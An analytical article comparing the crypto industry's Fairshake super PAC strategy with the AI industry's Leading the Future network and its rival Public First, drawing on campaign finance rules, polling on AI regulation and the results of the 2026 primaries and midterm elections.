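# Can the Fairshake super PAC playbook work for the AI industry?

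## What is the Fairshake playbook, and how did the AI industry copy it?

Fairshake is a political spending network that American cryptocurrency companies and their investors set up in 2023. In the 2024 elections it spent about $135 million on races for Congress, helping candidates of both parties who were friendly to crypto and attacking a few who were not. It got the result it wanted in most of those races, and politicians in both parties became friendlier to the industry. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives in artificial intelligence launched Leading the Future, a network that follows the same plan. They want light regulation of AI and one set of national rules instead of separate state laws. People in politics have argued since then about whether the plan can work for AI as it did for crypto, a subject few voters cared about. The congressional elections of November 2026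 were the first large test.

### Super PACs, ordinary PACs and nonprofits

Both networks rely on the super PAC, a legal form that grew out of two court rulings in 2010. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend without limit on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the caps on gifts to committees that only spend independently. A super PAC may therefore take any sum from a person or a company and spend all of it on an election, but it may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with a campaign. The ban on coordination is weak in practice because a campaign can publicly announce what it needs. Super PAC spending for or against candidates, which goes mostly to advertising, is called independent expenditures. Super PACs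 must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance.

Direct donations come under much tighter rules, so nobody can use them to put tens of millions of dollars into an election. A corporation may not give to a federal candidate, but it can set up an ordinary PAC that does, as the AI developer Anthropic did in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), the money has to come from employees, who give voluntarily and can each contribute up to $5,000 a year.

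Donors who want privacy use 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which don't have to name their funders, so their spending is often called "dark money". These nonprofits can campaign for or against candidates, but not as their primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigning must account for less than half of their spending. They can run as many ads about issues as they like.

Each dollar of political spending has the most influence in a primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate. Turnout is low, and the candidates usually belong to the same party, so voters cannot choose between them by party. Many candidates are also unknown, and a few million dollars of advertising may be most of what voters ever hear about them. By the general election, the parties are spending heavily themselves and most voters have taken sides. In a safe seat, one that a party is almost certain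 to win in November, the primary in effect decides who goes to Congress.

### Fairshake in 2024

Fairshake was the parent of two other committees. Defend American Jobs spent in Republican primaries and Protect Progress spent in Democratic ones, so the same donors could approach each party's voters under a name that suited those voters. Nearly four-fifths of the money came from three sources. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, gave $93.5 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, together gave $67 million, and the payments company Ripple gave $45 million.

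Accounts of Fairshake often confuse what it raised with what it spent. It reported receipts of $260 million from January 2023 to the end of 2024. Fairshake and its two affiliated committees spent about half as much, roughly $135 million, according to *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* in the AI-policy newsletter Transformer. The $119 million figure in *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (Claypool, 2024) is what crypto companies had given to super PACs and similar committees by August 2024. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on crypto money in politics, counted $64 million left over for the next elections. That is less than receipts minus spending, presumably because it covers only the parent committee's account.

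The first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running in California's Senate primary. Fairshake spent about $10 million on ads against her, and she lost to Adam Schiff, another Democrat. It then spent $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman who also lost his primary. The ads never mentioned crypto. Claypool describes them as unflattering claims unrelated to crypto policy. An ad supporting Jim Justice, a Republican running for the Senate, didn't mention crypto either.

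For the general election, Fairshake pledged $25 million to 18 House candidates, nine from each party. It spent about $10 million each on two Democrats running for the Senate, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. It spent the most in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, was up for reelection. In August, Fairshake announced $12 million for Brown's Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. It ended up spending about $40 million, and Moreno won.

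The people behind the campaign were open about its purpose. "Money moves the needle," Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told a reporter. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, promised "the resources to affect races and the makeup of institutions at every level". Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of Coinbase, was blunter: "Attacking crypto means risking your seat." The theory is that an industry can deter politicians without outspending everyone in every district, which it could not do anyway. If it publicly defeats a few critics and keeps a large sum in the bank, other politicians will worry that voting against it could lose them their seats.

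On this theory, the threat of spending can influence politicians before any ad runs. In March 2024, Vlasto said Fairshake had not decided whether to support or oppose Brown in Ohio and Jon Tester, a Democratic senator defending a seat in Montana. Tester, until then a skeptic, later voted for pro-crypto legislation. The Senate plans Fairshake announced in August included money against Brown but none against Tester.

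### What was new about it

Claypool is a research director at Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants to overturn *Citizens United*, and the report is openly hostile to crypto. But its figures come from federal filings, and its account of the method has held up well. Claypool grants that industries had always rewarded friends and threatened opponents. The new elements were the amount of money that came straight from companies and the open use of an unspent fund as a threat. Crypto companies had supplied 48 percent of the corporate money traced in that year's federal elections.

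Fairshake also didn't commit to a party. Other corporate donors gave mostly to party-aligned groups, favoring Republican groups over Democratic ones by nearly four to one. Fairshake could back either side in any race, and Claypool inferred that it was tacitly offering to stay out of races where both candidates were friendly to crypto.

Claypool also reasoned from the ads that if millions of Americans voted on crypto, Fairshake would presumably have appealed to them. A Federal Reserve survey found that only about 7 percent of Americans held or used crypto in 2023. Fairshake made its cause plain to candidates but hid it from voters, which suggests that the campaign needed voters to have no strong view on crypto rather than to support it.

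### How much the money explains

By August 2024, crypto's super PACs had got the result they wanted in 36 of the 42 primaries they entered, according to Claypool's count, and Transformer wrote that Fairshake won almost all of its races that year. A super PAC's win rate is the share of its races that ended as it wished, whether or not its money mattered, so a committee can raise its win rate simply by backing people who were already going to win.

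The defeats of Porter and Brown, which made Fairshake's reputation, are weak proof for a different reason. Either candidate might have lost anyway. Porter finished third against a field that included Schiff, a better-known and better-funded Democrat. Brown was defending a seat in a state that Donald Trump had carried in 2020, with Trump on the ballot again, and Claypool was already calling the seat vulnerable in August, before most of the $40 million arrived. Tester was vulnerable for the same reason and also lost, though Fairshake had announced no spending against him. The Ohio race was close enough for the money to have mattered, but the results can't show whether it did.

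Deterrence, however, depends more on what politicians believe caused a defeat than on what actually caused it. Claypool saw signs that the strategy was working when 71 House Democrats defied the Biden administration in May 2024 to pass a bill the industry wanted, and in reports that Kamala Harris's advisers were trying to "reset" relations with crypto companies. This evidence is only suggestive, since some of those Democrats may have liked the bill and a presidential campaign has its own reasons to court rich donors. Still, a member of Congress who thinks that $10 million ended Porter's Senate hopes will be wary of opposing the industry, even if the money didn't decide the race. That belief would probably fade if candidates the industry targeted began to win.

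Fairshake's method also angered some of its allies. Republicans accused it of betrayal for backing Democrats in Arizona and Michigan. Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, broke with it over Ohio, complaining of "selfish hidden agendas". A year later, Conway was among the announced supporters of Leading the Future.

### Leading the Future

The business site Georgia CEO published the launch statement under the title *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The statement lists these supporters besides Conway: Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, investor Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group promised independent expenditures in primaries and general elections to support candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who do not. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois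 and Ohio.

Much of this came directly from Fairshake, beginning with the staff. Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, still speaks for Fairshake. Vlasto had been an aide to two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. White also names Chris Lehane, the political consultant and Coinbase board member who helped establish Fairshake. Lehane now heads global affairs at OpenAI and took part in early conversations about the AI effort. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders were among Fairshake's largest donors, became the largest donor to Leading the Future.

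The AI network is also organized like Fairshake. The parent has two groups under it, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, handles issue advertising. In October 2025 it was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It also wrote a questionnaire asking candidates for their views on AI policy. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* compares this with Stand With Crypto, a group run by a Targeted Victory vice president, which scored candidates on their support for crypto. Late in 2025 the network chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress and had sponsored an AI safety bill. Think Big initially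 spent $118,350 against him.

The group's fundraising figures should be read as carefully as Fairshake's. At its launch, the group announced pledges of "more than $100 million." In April 2026 it claimed to have raised $125 million, but its FEC filings at the time disclosed $50 million. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted $75.1 million in receipts through the end of March 2026, nearly all of it from Andreessen Horowitz ($50 million) and the Brockmans ($25 million). Unpaid pledges may explain the gap between the claim and the filings, as may gifts to the nonprofit, which doesn't have to disclose them.

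Transfers between the committees can also inflate fundraising totals. The parent committee held $31.5 million at the end of June after sending $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding up the three committees' receipts counts that $20 million twice.

Leading the Future's disclosed money came almost entirely from one venture firm and one couple, although people call it the AI industry's super PAC. Fairshake, by contrast, drew much of its money from companies that ran crypto businesses. OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' political giving, and Meta put $65 million into separate super PACs for state races. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gave to the opposing side.

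### Public First

Within months, Leading the Future had a well-funded opponent from inside its own field, which Fairshake had not faced in crypto. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. It copies its rival's structure, with a nonprofit, Public First Action, working alongside three super PACs: Public First, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy for Democrats.

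Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Neither the company nor Public First mentioned the condition at the time, and the press assumed the money would pay for campaign ads. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* recounts that Anthropic disclosed the condition in April, after the newsletter asked whether the gift complied with the law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions. (Public Citizen had joined a complaint accusing Coinbase of breaking the same law in 2024.) Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had helped Public First, because politicians thought a rich ally would defend them, and suggested the network might be a "paper tiger". If so, Public First for a while got the same benefit that Fairshake got from its unspent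 millions.

In July the company gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) stated that the network may not spend either gift on helping or hurting candidates, whether in federal, state or local races. The money can still pay for public education about AI, which is hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action had already run ads telling viewers that New Jersey needs leaders like Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and asking them to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, since it does not directly tell anyone how to vote. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave the network $1 million.

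At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). This self-reported figure is for an operation built around a nonprofit, and it predates Anthropic's second gift. It is not directly comparable to Leading the Future's FEC receipts, because at least $20 million of it could not be spent on elections. In April, when Carson had already cited nearly $50 million in fundraising, the three super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million in spending.

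## Does public opinion on AI make the strategy harder than it was for crypto?

Fairshake could hide its cause from voters because few cared about crypto either way. Americans have much clearer views on AI, and large majorities in both parties want more regulation, while Leading the Future wants less. But an industry with an unpopular position can still get its way in Congress. Whether it does depends on salience, meaning how much the issue affects people's votes rather than their answers to pollsters.

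### The argument from salience

Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, made the case for taking the new super PACs seriously in a 2025 Twitter thread, which Algon reposted on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI risk. Eth argued that if voters rarely change their vote over an issue, and donors care about it intensely and spend skillfully, then politicians gain by siding with the donors, even against majority opinion.

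Suppose 70 percent of a district favors strict AI rules, but almost nobody would switch candidates over them. A member of Congress who backs the rules gains almost no votes, and could lose many if doing so brings millions of dollars in attack ads about inflation or immigration. On an issue like abortion, where people do switch, it is safer to oppose the donors than the voters.

Eth put AI in the same group as crypto, "at least for now", and expected the AI industry to become as dominant in Congress as crypto, "unless something changes". A few brave members could not prevent this, because a bill needs a majority and the party leaders who decide which bills get a vote also want donors' help in close races.

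Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, came to a similar view in October 2025 after talking to political consultants in Silicon Valley. He wrote that Marc Andreessen was trying the crypto strategy a second time and that "it will probably work again". Alexander compared it to the method of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, which can usually keep politicians in line just by being known to fund their opponents. He wrote that Leading the Future had $200 million, more than twice what AIPAC raised in 2024. Leading the Future had announced only "more than $100 million", which would put it roughly level with AIPAC. Alexander added that the plan would work "unless someone stops them" and asked readers to support candidates who favored AI safety laws.

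The replies on LessWrong were more doubtful. One commenter asked why other industries don't do the same if $100 million buys so much influence, and recalled studies finding that campaign spending changes few votes. Another looked for those studies and could not find them. A third answered that Fairshake's advantage must have been skill and connections, which would carry over to AI because many of the same people were involved. A later commenter thought Leading the Future was less skilled and therefore less worrying.

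The reply most relevant to Eth's argument was a guess that no amount of money could stop legislators from regulating AI, because AI would eventually become too frightening to leave alone. This is consistent with Eth's view that the strategy depends on AI staying a low-salience issue, but it implies that AI won't stay one.

### Why Eth changed course

A couple of months later, when Public First announced plans to spend $50 million to $100 million, Eth revised the forecast in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. Eth wrote that the new network could compete effectively with a smaller budget, and that the two efforts together might even strengthen the side that wants regulation.

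A politician faces a hard choice when all the big donors are on one side and the voters are on the other. If there are big donors on both sides, the politician can side with the voters and still have money for ads.

Eth also expected each extra dollar to have less effect, because the first ads in a primary introduce an unknown candidate, while later ones try to persuade people who already know the candidate. A network with half its rival's budget should therefore have more than half its rival's effect. Eth thought well-funded opposition would surprise politicians more than Leading the Future itself, because they had always known that AI companies could spend heavily.

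Finally, the fight between two rival super PACs could make AI a more prominent issue for voters, because it is a good news story and each side's spending draws attention to AI. If more people then vote based on AI, the strategy would be weaker, since it depends on voters being indifferent to the issue.

Eth is sympathetic to regulation, and parts of this forecast look optimistic. It assumed that Public First could spend its money on candidates, but Anthropic later gave the group $40 million that it was barred from spending that way. It is also unclear how many voters noticed the fight.

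### Who has heard of the super PACs?

Few Americans had heard of either super PAC in April 2026. Nine percent said they had heard of Leading the Future and 3 percent had heard of Fairshake, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association. Even the 9 percent may be too high, since the name "Leading the Future" can sound familiar to people who haven't heard of the group. When asked which groups were spending the most on the midterms, respondents most often picked oil and gas, which was wrong.

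These figures come from a survey for Politico. *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reported the survey on May 3, and Particle.news' *Tech-Backed Super PACs Top $100 Million* gives the sample as 2,035 adults.

The pollster is also called Public First but appears to have no connection to the super PAC network. It is a research consultancy based in London, and its website lists Google, Microsoft and Meta among the companies it has worked for. Its shareholders, advised by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), sold it to another consultancy in March 2025, months before Carson and Stewart announced their network. By October 2026 Politico was crediting its poll to "PF Global", as quoted in Political Wire's *Americans Don’t Trust Polls* (2026). PF Global may be the same firm under another name.

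In the survey's hypothetical matchups, where respondents knew what each candidate's backers wanted, they were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules. So the money could become a liability, but only if opponents tell voters about it. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Politico that his party should do that.

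### What Americans want done about AI

Pollsters with different political leanings have found similar views on regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter government regulation of AI, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026). Most voters also thought President Trump's administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

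*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found much the same in October. Sixty-six percent of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Among Democrats, 74 percent wanted more, compared with 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents. Even Rasmussen Reports, whose polls tend to lean Republican, found in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that nearly two-thirds of voters supported regulation in September.

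"More regulation" can mean many things, though. Leading the Future says it wants national rules, and some of these respondents might be satisfied with light ones. Politico's April survey separated strict regulation from broad principles that leave the details to companies, and the two answers reached two-thirds only when combined.

Concern about the technology is just as widespread. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing "too fast" and 8 percent said too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent were concerned that AI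 could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

The industry's most promising reply is probably that the US must stay ahead of China. In September, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether the country should accept falling behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

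### Do people vote on it?

Few American voters rank AI among their main concerns. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In that poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

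In a July poll for the news site Puck (2026), 4 percent named AI as the first or second most important issue facing the country. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. A new organization founded by Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Leading the Future had targeted, commissioned that poll and had reason to hope AI would rank higher, which makes the result more believable. The polls' questions differ too much to show a trend, but Navigator Research found in October that more people wanted Washington to make AI a priority, even if it came behind inflation. *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reports that about four in ten November voters called the economy the most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy.

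All this supports Eth's original premise, but "most important issue" questions are an imprecise measure of salience. In the Puck poll, only 2 percent each named abortion and gun rights, fewer than named AI, yet both issues plainly decide some people's votes. Polls can also count worry about AI under another issue, since someone who fears losing a job to AI may well answer "the economy". In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 84 percent of voters said AI threatened American workers, more than said so of foreign competition or illegal immigration.

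Questions about candidates come closer to measuring how AI affects votes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from September 29, 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But this measures their preference on AI alone. A Republican who likes guardrails may not vote for a Democrat to get them, and none of these polls asked people whether they would give up a candidate they otherwise liked.

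In a primary, however, voters can act on such a preference without crossing party lines. Super PAC money has the most influence in primaries, so the industry's best opportunities may also be the races where its unpopularity can hurt it most.

### Data centers

People who don't own crypto can ignore it. AI requires huge computing facilities called data centers, which are harder to ignore when a company wants to build one nearby and local electricity bills are rising. Cooper, in a hostile opinion piece for The American Prospect in June 2026, cites a Heatmap News poll in which Americans opposed data centers by 71 percent to 21. The 49-point swing from a year earlier implies that they were almost evenly divided then.

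Opposition to local data centers is broader than support for national restrictions. In the November exit polls, big majorities opposed having a data center built in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56 percent of voters favored limits on building data centers, including 69 percent of Democrats, 55 percent of independents and 43 percent of Republicans.

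*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the same day, voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centers and went against the centers in 40 of them. Because these are real votes, they are better evidence of what people want than any poll. But a ballot measure separates the issue from party and personality, so the results don't show whether the same people would reject a candidate over AI. Residents in places that hold such votes are also likely to have already organized against a project.

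Someone who votes against a data center may object only to the noise or the electricity bill, so the vote doesn't necessarily show support for AI safety laws. Eth expected Public First to stay out of fights over data centers. These fights still make Leading the Future's job harder, because they give voters a local reason to distrust the industry behind the super PAC.

Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, warns supporters of regulation against welcoming the public's growing attention to AI. Once AI becomes a major political issue, Leicht argues, people will blame it for whatever else is going wrong, and policy will follow the public mood instead of the merits. On this view, public attention could defeat the super PAC strategy and still produce bad laws. Leicht would rather both sides compromised early, and warns the industry that refusing all regulation gives its opponents a reason to stir up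 the public.

### Crypto had its holders

Crypto may have benefited from having voters with their own money in it. The Federal Reserve's figure of 7 percent of adults in 2023 comes to roughly 18 million people, enough to swing close elections if many of them voted on the issue. Those holders could use Stand With Crypto's candidate scores to decide whom to vote for.

This may not have mattered much, since Fairshake's ads did not appeal to crypto holders. When Politico polled on crypto again in May 2026, voters didn't consider it an important issue for candidates, according to the newsletter Opinion Today (2026). Holders may have helped in other ways, by calling congressional offices or by making the industry look like a popular movement. But the 2024 strategy could have worked without them.

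AI has far more users than crypto has holders, so in theory it could have a larger political base, but so far its users have not acted as one. Navigator Research found support for more regulation even among the heaviest AI users, and Leicht observes that widespread use has not improved AI's poor approval ratings.

The likely reason is that users and holders have different interests. A crypto holder gets richer if friendly laws push up the price. Someone who uses a chatbot at work gains nothing when a safety law is defeated, and might prefer a safer product. That could change if a law threatened to take the product away or make it much more expensive. Share ownership might also create a base of supporters. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report from June 2026, says both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public. Small investors would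 then have a stake more like a crypto holder's, although Anthropic's shareholders would own part of a company that funds the other side.

The bigger difference between the two industries is in the rest of the electorate. Most people are wary of AI, as they were of crypto, but they keep getting reasons to think about AI, whereas they had little reason to think about crypto.

### Both parties are divided

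Fairshake needed allies in both parties, and Leading the Future has them. Among Republicans, Trump has resisted regulation and Senator Ted Cruz has championed a freeze on state AI laws. The network has also funded a PAC supporting Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida and endorsed Democratic Representative Ritchie Torres of New York. Cooper writes that Torres had "taken" $982,688 from the group, which must mean the group spent that amount on his behalf.

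Its opponents are just as mixed. Murphy, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, all want stronger action on AI. So do the Republican senator Josh Hawley and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Their reasons vary, and Leicht doubts they could agree on a new law, but blocking the industry's plans takes much less agreement.

Republican politicians who support the industry also disagree with their own voters about AI. According to *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), only 13 percent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles.

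Neither party has a consistent lead with voters on AI. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll had Republicans ahead by 42 to 40 percent on handling AI, within the margin of error, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll had Democrats ahead by 42 to 29 percent, with many voters seeing no difference or giving no opinion. This leaves room for a network that works with both parties, but also for Public First, and a politician who wants AI safeguards can find allies in either party.

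Working with both parties has also lost Leading the Future some goodwill at the White House, where it needed it most. Within months of the group's launch, NBC News reported that the White House was unhappy because the group planned to help Democrats as well as Republicans and had put a former aide to Chuck Schumer in charge. Republicans had made the same complaint about Fairshake, but in 2024 crypto was still trying to win over Washington. The AI industry already had a sympathetic president, and every Democrat it helped to elect could weaken him. If it had backed only Republicans, though, it would have had few allies left when the House changed hands.

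## Did the spending win elections in 2026, or did it backfire?

Leading the Future spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores out of Congress, and Bores lost the June primary. In November it spent several million dollars supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Both results have plausible explanations that have little to do with the money, although Bores's defeat looks like a success for the Fairshake playbook and the South Carolina defeat looks like a failure.

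### The attack on Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was running in New York's 12th District, the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June 23 primary was the contest that mattered. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety bill, which made him a good person to make an example of. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, explained in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that politicians who push for AI regulation without the industry's input should expect to become targets.

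A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic arm, described a similar motive in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, saying the attackers wanted to end Bores's career in retaliation for the RAISE Act. Leading the Future replied that it wanted a national framework and that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong".

Like Fairshake's ads, the ads against Bores focused on issues other than the industry's own. Bores used to work for Palantir, a data company that has sold software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. According to City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine, the second ad accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE". The charge was odd coming from a network whose announced supporters included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale,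 but it was well chosen for Democratic voters in Manhattan. Bores's campaign called the claims "false and defamatory" in a letter, and told voters that AI investors were trying to punish a legislator for regulating them.

Some AI company employees backed Bores. By early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $186,000 in donations to him from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the attack ads.

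### Who spent what

Published totals for the race range from under $10 million to $27 million, mostly because they stop at different dates or include different groups. In early June, Transformer reported that Think Big, the Leading the Future committee that ran the attacks, had spent $4.17 million. Think Big's report to the FEC (2026) put the total at $6.46 million through June 10. Stan put the final figure at a little over $8.1 million.

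Rogelberg's figure of $19 million for the other side covers every pro-safety super PAC that supported Bores. Stan gives about $15 million for Public First alone. Sledge found the two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, which would put Public First closer to $13 million. The remaining $4 million to $6 million presumably came from allied groups. One was Dream NYC, whose donors include staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and which had reported $1.67 million to the FEC (2026) by June 11. Another was You Can Push Back, funded by Chris Larsen, who co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's largest donors.

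The full total of about $27 million seems right, because *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives a combined $105.6 million for the three most expensive competitive races, and subtracting the other two leaves roughly that amount. Bores's supporters therefore outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

### A critic beaten, or an attack that failed?

On June 22, the day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in The Argument that Leading the Future could not rely on the voter indifference that had helped Fairshake, because Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper called the group "a bet against AI's own importance" made by people who were building AI. Bores had gained support since the attacks began, and Piper took this as a sign that the bet was failing.

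Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39 percent of the vote. The simplest reading is that the industry went after a critic and the critic lost. That alone may deter a legislator who is thinking about sponsoring an AI bill.

But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In the victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies on both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had been the favorite, with $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. So Leading the Future may not have caused the defeat, and the winner was no friendlier to it.

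Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios that the attacks had helped Bores. Calvin said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and came close to winning because of the backlash. He also noted that the network did not celebrate Bores's loss. When Axios asked about the loss, Josh Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported national rules with "strong and smart guardrails".

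It's hard to tell how much of Bores's rise came from backlash, because pro-Bores groups spent $19 million over the same period and little-known candidates often gain as an election approaches. The polls don't settle the question either. *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that, of the polls both networks shared with Transformer in March, Public First's had Bores ahead while Leading the Future's did not.

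Still, the attack probably helped Bores by drawing money to his side, whether or not it offended voters. Jobs and Democracy presented its spending as a response to the effort to end Bores's career. Without the attack, much of the $19 million might have gone elsewhere. Eth had predicted that a rival network would make the industry's threats less frightening, and here the rival network outspent the attacker. But Public First didn't get what it wanted either, which Kovacevich thought was to boast of electing a champion of AI regulation.

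### The other primaries

The rest of Leading the Future's primary record looks much better. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. But Kovacevich observed that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway.

The tech industries had more trouble in Illinois in March, where several open seats had competitive races. Their ads were mostly about fighting Trump and supporting liberal policies, and rarely mentioned AI or crypto, according to Fortune (2026). The spending still became controversial. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who won the Senate primary by nearly eight points.

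In Utah, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won a state Senate primary on the same day Bores lost. But attacking the industry didn't work for Karianne Lisonbee, who lost a congressional primary in Utah to Representative Blake Moore. She had tried to make a huge proposed data center the main issue, and Moore had not directly opposed it.

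### November

Democrats won the November elections by a margin almost nobody had predicted. Hashim (2026) wrote the next day in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, after winning in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. Republicans backed by AI money were therefore likely to do badly whatever voters thought of AI.

White counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. More than half of the Democratic share was probably spent on the fight over Bores. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses Transformer's total of $72.3 million, which is lower presumably because the trackers include different committees, and divides it by what the groups wanted. On this count, the industry side, which is trying to copy Fairshake, spent $27.9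 million and was outspent by groups that want more regulation, which spent $44.4 million.

Very little of this money went to races that could decide control of Congress. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent a total of about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

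The only competitive race it spent heavily on was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican, Darline Graham. Stan puts the spending by two of its super PACs at $4.8 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the total at nearly $4.1 million, including money for Graham's primary runoff, and Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records by November 6. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

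Hashim calls this the only competitive race the network spent money in, while Gage counts three and says the network lost them all. The other two were House races in Montana, where it spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, and North Carolina, where it spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout. The North Carolina money went to Buckhout's primary, which may be why Hashim left that race out. A separate pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, also spent on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

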